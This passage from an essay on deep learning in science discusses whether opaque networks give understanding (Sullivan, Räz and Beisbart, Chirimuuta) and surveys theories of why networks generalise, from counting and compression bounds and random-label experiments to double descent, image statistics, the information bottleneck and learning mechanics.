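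Sullivan makes the same point about a whole model. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of coin sit on a grid, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated even though a coin can stay put without a majority of its own kind around it. We can see from this how mild preferences could divide a city without following each coin or knowing whether the modeller used a computer or a chessboard. To show that such preferences did divide a real city, researchers needed evidence about people, and some limited evidence arrived only years later, in the early 1990s. Until then the model had a high level of what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is used to study. It gave a how-possibly explanation, which describes a possible cause without showing that it is the actual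 one.

Sullivan accepts that a scientist who knew only a model's inputs and outputs would understand very little by using it, but she denies that networks are that opaque. Their designers choose the architecture and the training method, check the results on new data, and can use tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output. She thinks the hidden part is mostly implementation.

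She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. The "deep patient" network used the records of about 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 medical conditions, including schizophrenia, and was more accurate than its rivals. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its designers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so one can infer little about a patient from the fact that they were tested. To Sullivan, this suggests that the network tracked both disease and doctors' decisions to order tests. The network can suggest hypotheses, but it can't yet explain why people fall ill.

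Another network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless, and its designers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Sullivan finds much less link uncertainty in this case because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. A doctor can use the network to help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, though mainly for white patients, since most of the training photographs showed white skin.

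The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women on a standard measure of classification. Its designers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb shape both orientation and facial features. But they acknowledged that the network also responded to grooming and to conventions for profile pictures, which are unrelated to those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of the origins of sexual orientation. She argues that since the three networks are equally opaque but differ so much in the understanding they provide, the difference must come from the link.

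The comparison shows that the link matters, but it cannot show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity was the same in all three cases. Similarly, if three plants get the same amount of water but different amounts of light, and one thrives, we learn that light matters but not whether more water would have helped.

### What Räz and Beisbart object to

Räz and Beisbart made that point in their reply to Sullivan. Their first full objection concerns the factorial. We can use a program for factorials without looking inside it because we know what a factorial is, and one line defines it for every number. But a network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶, and it is unclear which function it is supposed to compute over them.

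One candidate for the function is the correct classification of every image. People know its values only for labelled images, of which MNIST has 70,000. Most of the 10²³⁶ possible images are meaningless speckle, but those that show a digit are still far too many to go through, and nobody has a rule that picks them out. The other candidate is the function the network computes, mistakes included. Anyone can run the network to get its value for a given image, but there is no short description of the whole function, and researchers sometimes cannot predict how a small change to the image will alter the output. We have no description of either function comparable to the definition of a factorial, or to the "absolute difference" that describes the six-weight network. I think this objection succeeds. The factorial example shows that we can ignore *how* a program computes a function when we know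 *which* function it computes, but we don't know this for most networks.

Räz and Beisbart next ask what kind of understanding Sullivan's networks provide. Predictive accuracy is necessary for an explanation, since a model that does not reproduce a phenomenon can hardly explain it, but it is not sufficient. Ptolemy predicted the motions of the planets accurately, yet his circles around the Earth do not explain why the planets move as they do. A how-possibly explanation would be worth more than accurate prediction alone, but Räz and Beisbart doubt that the deep patient network gives one. The network shows how it is possible to *predict* schizophrenia from medical records, whereas a how-possibly explanation of schizophrenia would describe a way the illness could arise, as Schelling's model does for segregation.

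Räz and Beisbart agree that networks are good at suggesting new hypotheses. They also grant that networks can add to objectual understanding, for instance by revealing which conditions tend to occur together. If Sullivan means only objectual understanding, they mostly agree with her. But they think she is wrong about explanatory understanding, which requires something close to the actual reasons why a thing happens.

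The last step concerns why networks succeed at all. Networks can memorise images with randomly assigned labels, yet they generalise to new images when trained on correct labels, and theorists do not agree on what explains the difference. Räz and Beisbart argue that as long as scientists do not know why a network succeeds, it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons, like the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Such a network may rely on features unrelated to why the phenomenon occurs.

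Some researchers hope that better theory will help. If mathematicians could prove that a network performs well even in the worst case, it would probably not be relying on accidental correlations. This seems too optimistic unless the proof also covers distribution shifts. A network that tells cows from camels by the background could still be guaranteed 95% accuracy on photographs from the original source.

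### Can the link be separated from the model?

Sullivan could answer that the problem in the pneumonia case is link uncertainty, because a model that relies on a misleading correlation is badly connected to the world. Räz and Beisbart reply that the features a network uses and the way it combines them are facts about the network. They conclude that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model cannot be neatly separated, since reducing one typically reduces the other.

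Schelling's model is a problem for the strongest version of this claim, because a model can be fully understood while its link to the world remains uncertain. Its rule fits in one sentence, and Schelling understood it, but for years nobody tested whether it described real cities.

Scientists cannot have a secure link without knowing roughly what the model responds to, although they can understand a model without having such a link. Suppose the doctors who supplied the melanoma photographs had usually laid a ruler next to the moles that worried them, and the network had learned to respond to rulers. Medical knowledge about moles and cancer would be just as extensive, and the network might be just as accurate on similar photographs, but we could learn nothing about moles from it. For the medical knowledge to connect this network to melanoma, someone needs evidence that the network responds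 to the mole.

The orbit network is an even clearer case, because the researchers had generated its data from Newton's laws and had nothing left to discover about the target. They still had to study the network to find out whether its forecasts used anything like a force, and then they disagreed about the result.

Sullivan could accept much of this. She never said that scientists can know nothing about a network, and she wants them to check for proxies. They can often do so without tracing any weights, for example by covering the ruler and seeing whether the output changes. Her argument shows that scientists can ignore much of a model's detail, and that even a transparent model explains nothing without evidence about the world. Räz and Beisbart have shown that scientists cannot ignore what a network responds to. The remaining disagreement is about how much scientists currently know about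 what a given network responds to, which surely varies between networks.

### Prediction against understanding in neuroscience

A similar dispute exists in neuroscience, where researchers increasingly use networks they do not understand to model the brain. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta examined models of the motor cortex and the visual system and argued that networks predict the activity of neurons better than older, simpler models but give scientists less understanding of the brain. Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner deny that this trade-off is fundamental. They argue that networks, though hard to understand, offer neuroscience a new perspective on complex systems, which scientists can combine with the results of other methods.

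The planetary experiments partly support both sides. Liu and colleagues found that networks given more past positions forecast better but encoded force less precisely. Christou and colleagues improved forecasts by adding physics. Together, these results suggest that accuracy and understanding can conflict in a particular choice of model without conflicting in general. Planets are an easy case, however, because their motion follows a short law. Nobody knows whether the activity of the motor cortex does. If it doesn't, the most accurate model may always be too complicated to give the kind of understanding Chirimuuta has in mind.

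Florian Boge, another philosopher, raises a worry that would remain even if researchers could easily look inside their networks. He argues that trained networks are instruments for prediction and do not explain anything in themselves, and that it can be unclear *what* they have learned as well as how they compute it. A network might then lead scientists to discover a pattern that they could use and check but lacked the concepts to describe.

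The orbit studies avoided this difficulty because physicists had already solved it. Internò and colleagues knew to look for a force, and Liu and colleagues knew to look for the parameters of an ellipse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Symbolic regression needs less guidance, but in the original study people still chose two masses and a distance as the variables for its formulas. An astronomer in Ptolemy's time with the same network and tools would have had no reason to supply the masses, and might well have searched the network for circles.

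## Why do trained networks succeed on data they have not seen?

The orbit network made accurate forecasts for solar systems outside its training data, and image classifiers are similarly accurate on new photographs. Räz and Beisbart's last objection to Sullivan was that theorists do not agree on why networks succeed on new data. A network usually has so many weights that countless settings fit the training examples, and many of those would fail on new data.

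An explanation of why trained networks succeed on new data must also account for the cases where they fail. The same network, trained in the same way, can do well on new examples in one case and no better than guessing in another, so a feature it has in both cases cannot account for the difference. An explanation must also do more than certify success. A test score shows that a network does well on new data without giving any reason for it, and a theorem can do the same.

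### A bound from counting

Statistical learning theory, the classical approach, starts from the problem that a function may fit its training examples by luck. If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right, but there is no reason to expect that person to get the next ten right. Similarly, when training chooses among a huge number of functions, one of them may fit the training examples by luck and still do badly on new ones. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the gap between a function's error on the training examples and its true error, meaning its error rate on new examples from the same source.

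The simplest bound takes two steps. For one function fixed before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that its error on *n* random examples differs from its true error by more than ε. That chance is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). With *H* candidate functions, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most *H* times as large. Setting 2*H*e^(−2*n*ε²) equal to a small failure probability *d* and solving for ε gives

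gap ≤ √((ln *H* + ln(2/*d*)) / 2*n*)

With probability at least 1 − *d*, this holds for all *H* functions at once, and therefore for whichever one training produces. For example, MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the failure probability *d* can be set to 0.05. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible states, so ln *H* is about 22.2 million.

| Candidates before training | ln *H* | Limit on the gap |
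|---|---|---|
| One function | 0 | 0.006 |
| All functions describable in 10,000 bits | 6,931 | 0.24 |
| All networks with a million 32-bit weights | about 22.2 million | 13.6 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound of 13.6 rules out no possible error rate. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 4.4 billion images.

Learning theorists have subtler measures of a class's capacity than counting its functions. Capacity is the class's flexibility in fitting whatever labels the data might have. One measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Capacity can differ greatly from the number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(*ax*), which have a single parameter but an infinite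 VC dimension, because a large enough *a* makes the curve oscillate as often as needed.

The central theorem of the field is that a class has a guarantee of this kind, called uniform convergence, exactly when its capacity is finite. Practitioners concluded that they should either keep the class small or use a large one with a penalty for complexity, a form of regularisation that gives up some fit to the training data. On this view, a network that generalises does so because its class is simple or because its training traded fit for simplicity.

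### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this view to the test. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. Nothing connected the pictures to the labels any more, so there was nothing to learn. They then trained the same networks with the same settings on both versions, and did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. These are the results for networks of the Inception type without regularisation:

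| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on the true labels. The networks even fitted images made of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

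The network, the training procedure and the images were the same with true and random labels, which rules out several explanations. The VC dimension is a property of the class of functions, so it is the same in both cases. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels, and the experiment suggests that for these networks it is about as high as it can be. Uniform stability measures how much a training procedure's result can change when one example changes, and it does not depend on the labels either.

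Explicit regularisation improves accuracy on unseen data, but it does not explain most of the success either. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Accuracy was 89.05% with both and 85.75% with neither. Regularisation also did not prevent memorisation. A network trained with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, still fitted 91% of the random labels assigned to ImageNet images.

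Gradient descent reached functions that fit random labels, which counts against the defense of the classical view that training reaches only a small class of the functions the weights allow. Fitting random labels does not take an unusually large network, either. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *k* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples of *k* numbers each. That is about 102,000 weights for their CIFAR-10 images, and their network had 1.6 million.

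*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on randomly labeled images still learn properties of those images, and that this can help or hurt when the networks later train on new images.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Gradient descent might still reach only a much smaller set of functions when the labels are real. Many theorists therefore tried to prove bounds for that set, usually by measuring the size of the trained weights or how far they had moved from their starting values.

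Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that a generalization bound should be small, apply to the network as trained, vary with width and depth as the real error does, and grow with the share of wrong labels. No known bound did all of this. They added that a bound should also shrink as the training set grows, and tested this by training a five-layer network on MNIST with training sets of different sizes *n*. The test error fell roughly in proportion to *n*^−0.43, while two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as *n*^0.68. With ten times the data, the error dropped to about 37% of its former value and the bounds became at least 4.8 times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples to fit. The bounds did better when training used larger batches,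 but their growth in an ordinary setting shows that the theory behind them is incomplete.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence itself can be the problem. In their constructed settings, which include a linear classifier and a wide neural network, gradient descent learns functions with a true error of at most some small ε. Yet even if a uniform bound covers only the functions that gradient descent learns from one training set or another, the best possible bound on the gap between training error and true error is at least about 1 − ε. These functions all do well on new data, so the bound can be that large only if a function learned from one training set can misclassify nearly every example in another. Nagarajan and Kolter describe the learned boundaries between classes as simple on the whole, with "microscopic complexities" that hardly affect accuracy on new data but ruin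 a guarantee that must hold for all the functions at once.

These are constructed cases, and uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation. The result also does not contradict the central theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one source of data.

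Noisy labels give a simpler reason to doubt that we should look for a small gap between training error and true error. Suppose the labels are partly random, so that even the best possible classifier would be wrong on 10% of cases. A network that fits every training label has zero training error and a true error of at least 10%. As Sterkenburg and colleagues show, its gap is then at least 10 percentage points however much data it gets, although it might be close to the best possible classifier.

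### Do complexity measures predict the gap?

A quantity from a vacuous bound could still predict which networks generalise better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings that included depth, width, learning rate and batch size. They calculated 40 complexity measures for each network and checked, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger generalisation gap. A measure's score was the share of pairs it ranked correctly minus the share it ranked wrongly.

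They realised that a measure can easily score well for the wrong reason. In their experiments, a measure that records only a network's depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random would score 0.362, which means ranking about 68% of pairs correctly. Depth influences the gap, so anything that follows depth will correlate with the gap too. They therefore also computed a stricter score by changing one setting at a time and averaging over the settings, and the depth measure's score dropped to 0.11.

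Many measures based on the size of the weights predicted the gap between training and test performance poorly, and some ranked networks in the wrong direction. For example, networks with higher complexity under a well-known bound tended to have smaller gaps. The best measures overall were based on sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), judged each measure by its worst case instead of its average and found that no existing measure did better than a coin flip. Most could predict the effect of a larger training set, but all had difficulty with changes in width and depth. This is a fair test of an explanation, because if low sharpness were *the* reason networks generalise, it should still predict the gap when an experimenter changes the width. The results fit better with sharpness being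 one of several causes, or a symptom of one.

### Double descent

According to classical statistics, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets larger. It falls while the model picks up real patterns and rises once the model has enough freedom to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent, in which the error peaks around the size at which the model can just fit every training example, then falls again, sometimes below the bottom of the U. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent back to at least 1989 and shows that it also occurs in simple linear models.

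Linear models also make it easier to see how extra weights can help. Suppose a model's output is the sum of its weights, and a single training example requires the output to be 2. If the model has one weight, that weight must be 2. With two weights, the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all fit. Gradient descent starting from zero raises both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. Its sum of squares is 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3). With four weights, gradient descent from zero sets each to 0.5, and the sum of squares is 1.

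A model just large enough to fit its training data, including the noise, can do so in roughly one way, which may require large weights that nearly cancel out. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and the training procedure determines which one it learns. For linear models, gradient descent starting from zero selects a fit with small weights. Small weights often produce a smooth function that varies little between the training points.

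Wilson describes something similar in a deep network. As he widened it, the number of directions in which the data determined the weights rose until the network fitted its training data and then fell, while the test loss improved. This may seem strange partly because model size is being measured by the number of weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that another group counted the effective parameters of several simpler methods instead and recovered the U-shaped curve, though that analysis did not cover deep networks.

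Double descent refutes the old objection that large networks should overfit, but it does not explain why the solution with small weights should be close to the truth.

### The preference for simple solutions

Many theorists answer that training prefers simple solutions and that simple solutions tend to generalise. Wilson holds that this is enough to explain the networks' success and that much of the theory is decades old. He would let a model express almost any function but give it a mild preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of *x* up to 150 and a penalty that increases with the power. It fits a straight line to data that lie on one and uses the high powers only when they are needed to fit the data, yet it can also fit pure noise. Wilson also repeats the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process, an older statistical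 method, and gets much the same behaviour, so the behaviour is not unique to neural networks.

The counting bound has a version that suits this idea. Before seeing the data, someone divides a total weight of 1 among all the candidate functions. If *P* is the share of the function that training picks, then with probability at least 1 − *d*

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*d*)) / 2*n*)

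Equal shares of 1/*H* give almost the same bound as before. A natural unequal choice is to give a share of about 2^−*b* to each function that takes *b* bits to describe. The bound then depends on the description length of the learned function, not on how many other functions the network could have expressed. If the trained weights of a million-weight network can be compressed to 10,000 bits, the limit on the gap for 60,000 images falls from 13.6 to 0.24.

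Unlike the VC dimension, this bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them usually cannot have a shorter description than that. With that length, the formula gives a limit of about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that does no better than guessing on new images.

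Generalization bounds have improved a good deal. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used off-the-shelf compression software to get the first non-vacuous bounds for modern image networks. Such bounds often cover only the compressed copy of a network, which may behave a little differently from the original. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended an influential bound of this type to the original network.

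In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) describe a network's weights by a smaller set of coordinates, rounded to save bits. According to Wilson, they showed that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability. For comparison, the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had an error rate between 11% and 14% with true labels. Later versions of the bound cover language models with billions of weights.

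A 16.6% bound on the error is a weak guarantee, since an ordinary test set of 10,000 images gives a much tighter one. The value of these bounds must therefore come from what they explain. Lotfi and colleagues seem to agree. They call earlier non-vacuous bounds uninformative about why deep learning works, and they argue for bounds that do not depend on the data. Such bounds are attractive because, when part of the training data is used to choose the code, the rest acts much like a test set, and the bound can become tight without explaining anything.

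Compression bounds explain part of the difference between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones. A theorem links short descriptions to small gaps between training and test error, and the network trained on true labels has a short description, while the one trained on random labels cannot. The bounds do not explain why a short function fits photographs of frogs and lorries, or why training finds it.

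On the second question, Wilson argues that solutions which tolerate small changes to the weights have shorter descriptions, because the weights need less precision. These solutions also take up more of the space of possible weights, and their share grows with network size, so almost any search will tend to find them. As evidence, he cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If that holds widely, gradient descent finds good solutions quickly but is not the reason they generalise well. Wilson admits that it is not yet known why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

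Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explaining this success by the simplicity of the learned function hides an assumption about the world. Classical theory proves that a simple *class* of functions has a small gap between training and test error, whatever the source of the data. The new accounts call *individual functions* simple, for example because they have small weights or short descriptions. Whether an individual function is simple depends on the language used to describe it, since a suitable code can make any function short. The theorem requires people to fix the code before they see the data, but it gives no reason to expect that the functions that fit will be short in that code. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the same problem affects compression bounds, which are tight only when a compressible function happens to fit.

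In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a method that picks the smallest weights among all solutions that fit the training data had a test error of 1.2% on MNIST, and the weights had a norm (a measure of their overall size) of about 220. When the researchers first passed the images through a standard filter, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved. The more accurate solution was therefore the more complex one, if complexity is measured by the size of the weights.

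A bias toward simplicity can also cause failures. The rule "grass means cow" may well take fewer bits to write down than any description of a cow's shape, so a network biased toward short rules could learn to identify cows by the grass in the background.

### Structure in the data

If simple functions succeed only on data that suit them, explaining why a network succeeds requires describing the data. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that classical theory leaves this out. Its guarantees have to hold for every possible source of data, whereas networks only have to work on the sources people give them.

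Images turn out to be very unusual data. In the 1990s Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a park in New Jersey and measured how much of the contrast came from coarse structure and how much from fine detail. For a spatial frequency *k*, which is high for fine detail, the strength of the contrast followed a power law:

*S*(*k*) = *A* / *k*^(2 − η), with η about 0.19

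A power law has no preferred scale, so the statistics look the same when a photographer zooms in or out. The pattern also survived turning every pixel pure black or pure white, which changed η only to 0.20. Ruderman attributed the pattern to the way images are made up of objects of all sizes. Two neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and have similar brightness, while brightness jumps at the edges. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz later found very similar power laws in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

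Power laws of this kind concern pairs of pixels. Pairs can indicate whether two pixels belong to the same object, but Batterman and Woodward argue that telling a dog from a cat takes correlations among three or more. An artificial example with three pixels shows how two classes can differ only in their three-way correlations. An even number of pixels are white in class A (none or two), and an odd number are white in class B (one or three). All the patterns within a class are equally common.

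| Chance that | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| a given pixel is white | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| two given pixels are both white | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| all three are white | 0 | 1/4 |

Single pixels and pairs of pixels don't distinguish these classes, but triples do. Batterman and Woodward report a similar comparison on real data, done with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch. For each MNIST digit, they plotted how often two pixels a fixed distance apart were both white, then added a third pixel at a fixed offset. The three-pixel plots distinguished the digits, such as sevens from fours, much better than the two-pixel plots.

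The presence of this information does not prove that networks use it. To argue that they do, Batterman and Woodward rely on Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt, who found that networks learn simple statistics first. In a small model that they could analyse exactly, the boundary between two classes depended at first only on the average of each class, then also on how widely each class was spread, and finally on higher-order correlations. They also trained larger networks on artificial copies of CIFAR-10. All the copies matched the original's averages and pairwise correlations, and some also matched higher-order correlations. These results also suggested that networks learn simple statistics first, though Batterman and Woodward call them somewhat preliminary.

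This account also predicts that networks should do worse on data such as tables of customers' ages and incomes, which have no smooth regions or neighbouring pixels. Studies published in 2022 did find that methods based on decision trees beat deep networks on typical tables. A critic could say that a bias toward smooth functions is just another restriction on the class of functions the network can learn, and that the explanation need not mention the data. Batterman and Woodward reply that the network has the same bias whether it is trained on real or random labels, but only the real labels let it find a smooth function that fits.

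However, the random-label experiment is a problem for part of their account. Zhang and colleagues changed the labels but not the images, so the power laws were the same in both cases. The structure of images therefore cannot by itself explain why one network generalised and the other did not, since only the relation between images and labels differed. The digit comparison is stronger evidence than the power laws because it concerns that relation. It shows that sevens and fours have different correlations among triples of pixels, and shuffling the labels would leave only chance differences between the classes.

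The data alone cannot explain this success either. Zhang and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to train a fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It had 1.7 million weights, about as many as Inception, and also fitted every training example, but its test accuracy was 52%, against 86% for Inception. Both networks were trained on the same data, so the difference must come from the networks. Inception applies small filters across the whole image, which suits data in which nearby pixels are related. An explanation therefore has to describe how the functions a network tends to learn match its data.

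Batterman and Woodward give a real explanation of this kind for images, though only in outline. They name features of the data that make a difference and show what should happen without them, but they cannot calculate how large the error will be. Sterkenburg and colleagues call such work something of a retreat because it replaces one general principle with separate studies of each domain. A correct answer may require those studies, because if every preference suits some data and not others, no general theory can explain why networks succeed without also describing the data they succeed on.

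### The information bottleneck

One proposal tries to describe the match between network and data in general terms. In the information bottleneck method, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced around 2000, the aim is to summarise an input *X* in a way that forgets as much of it as possible while keeping what is relevant to a label *Y*. The best summary *T* minimises

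*I*(*X*; *T*) − β *I*(*T*; *Y*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and β sets how much relevance counts against brevity. Tishby and others later proposed that deep networks do this without anyone asking them to. On their account, training first fits the labels and then enters a long phase in which the hidden layers discard irrelevant detail, and this second phase is why networks generalise.

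Räz (2020), in *Understanding Deep Learning With Statistical Relevance*, connects this to an older theory of explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that we explain an event by giving the factors that change its probability. Suppose that recovery from an illness depends on a patient's age group and that, within each group, nothing else makes a difference. Salmon calls such a division into age groups homogeneous. Dividing the groups further by hair colour would add no relevant information, and merging them would lose some. Räz proves that homogeneous divisions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics, the shortest summaries of data that lose nothing relevant. The information bottleneck generalises these statistics, so a network that solved the bottleneck problem would sort its inputs by statistical relevance.

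Räz describes the resulting explanation as "general, mathematical, and sub-causal". It is sub-causal because the features it counts as relevant need not be causes. In blurred photographs, where an animal's shape leaves some doubt, grass raises the probability that the animal is a cow. Grass therefore counts as relevant, although it has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow. This type of explanation can account for a network's success on data from the same source, but it gives no reason to expect success anywhere else.

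It also depends on networks behaving as the bottleneck theory claims, and Andrew Saxe and colleagues found in 2019 that many do not. In their experiments, the compression phase depended mainly on the rule that units apply to their sums. It appeared with rules that level off at both ends, because large sums then all give nearly the same output, but not with the common rule that replaces negative sums with zero. Networks without the phase could still generalise, and some with it did not. This seems to rule out compression of this kind as the general reason networks succeed. Räz's theorem is unaffected, but it is about what an ideal summary would be, and experiments are needed to show whether trained networks come close to one.

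### Why networks generalise and what one network does

Explaining why networks generalise might not help people understand a particular network, as Batterman and Woodward say of their own account. The correlations that a network uses may be so complicated that they correspond to nothing people have a word for. People could then know that a network recognises dogs by correlations among many pixels without being able to say which correlations or describe them in terms of ears and tails.

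Batterman and Woodward want to know what networks have in common that lets them learn from images, whereas someone interpreting a network wants to know why that network, trained on its data, gave a particular answer. Batterman and Woodward also think that making a network interpretable would not automatically explain why networks work so well.

Compression bounds have the same limitation. They depend on the length of a network's description and its number of training errors, so two networks that match on both get the same guarantee even if one responds to moles and the other to rulers.

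## Does training follow laws, and do the laws explain it?

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of how a network's weights change during training, from their random starting values to their final ones, is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, in a paper published in April 2026 and revised in November. Mechanics in physics studies how forces move objects through space, and in training, gradients move a network through the space of its possible weights. Generalisation bounds and the statistics of photographs don't describe this movement, because the bounds apply to whatever function training produces and the statistics describe the data a network trains on.

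### The plan for a mechanics of learning

A large network has too many weights to track individually, so learning mechanics studies aggregates, such as the loss averaged over many examples. Physicists similarly relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without tracking individual molecules. Simon and colleagues also prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees for the worst case, such as generalisation bounds. A measured loss of 2.0 or 3.0 would refute a forecast of 2.4, but no experiment could conflict with the limit of 13.6 on the error gap of a million-weight network.

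They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible, each with a counterpart in physics:

| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases with exact solutions | Networks without nonlinear units | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinitely wide networks | A gas of infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's laws |
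| Training settings with separable effects | Learning rate and batch size | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether flow in a pipe is turbulent |
| Behaviour common to very different systems | Similar representations in different networks | Phase transitions |

Researchers can separate the effects of training settings such as learning rate and batch size. Suppose a network takes two steps with learning rate *r*, each on 100 examples. Because the weights barely move between the two steps, a single step with learning rate 2*r* on all 200 examples ends in nearly the same place. Doubling both settings and halving the number of steps therefore changes little. Engineers use related reasoning to carry settings from small models to large ones.

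Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests a shared and perhaps simple cause. There is also evidence that networks trained on different data develop similar internal representations, but this is less settled because the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for the finished theory:

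- fundamental: it follows in the end from the equations of training
- mathematical: it makes exact quantitative statements
- predictive: repeatable measurements confirm its claims
- comprehensive: one picture covers training, internal representations and final weights
- intuitive: it is simple and makes the subject less mysterious
- useful: engineers can build on it
- humble: it is explicit about where it breaks down

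Two of these demands resemble de Regt's conditions for understanding, since he also wanted theories to agree with observation and to be intelligible to scientists. The demand that the theory be fundamental goes further, because a formula fitted to measurements can be mathematical, predictive and useful without anyone knowing why it holds.

### Two weights and an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, whose units only add up their weighted inputs. Extra layers change how such a network learns, because the weights of different layers multiply one another, even though a single layer could compute anything the deeper network can.

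The smallest example has one weight per layer, *a* and *b*, so it multiplies its input by *ab*. Suppose the correct multiplier is *s* and the loss is ½(*s* − *ab*)². If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the weights change almost continuously:

d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*),  d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

If *a* and *b* start out equal, they stay equal. Writing *u* for the product *ab*, the product rule gives d*u*/d*t* = (*a*² + *b*²)(*s* − *u*), and since *a*² and *b*² both equal *u*,

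d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

The product grows slowly at first because *u* is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches *s*. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to get from a starting value *u*₀ to any later value *u*:

*t* = (1/2*s*) ln[*u*(*s* − *u*₀) / (*u*₀(*s* − *u*))]

Here are the times for two values of *s*, starting from *u*₀ = 0.001:

| Share of final value reached | *s* = 4 | *s* = 1 |
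|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 2.35 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 4.55 |

When the product with *s* = 4 is half learned, the one with *s* = 1 has only reached about 0.008. This difference comes from the second layer, because with a single weight the equation would be d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u*, and both would be half learned at about *t* = 0.69.

Larger linear networks behave like many such pairs side by side. Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength *s*. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitable, the network learns each pattern separately, following the equation above, with the strongest first. They tested this on data generated from a branching tree, in which broad divisions split into finer ones. According to *Neural networks* (2023), later work with deep linear networks captured,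 at least in outline, how infants' concepts separate into finer ones as the infants develop.

This derivation explains why a network may seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve suddenly, as people had often seen in practice. It also shows that a stronger pattern or larger starting weights would shorten the wait. The formula was a good approximation even for networks that started from small random weights, and for a nonlinear network on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warned that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

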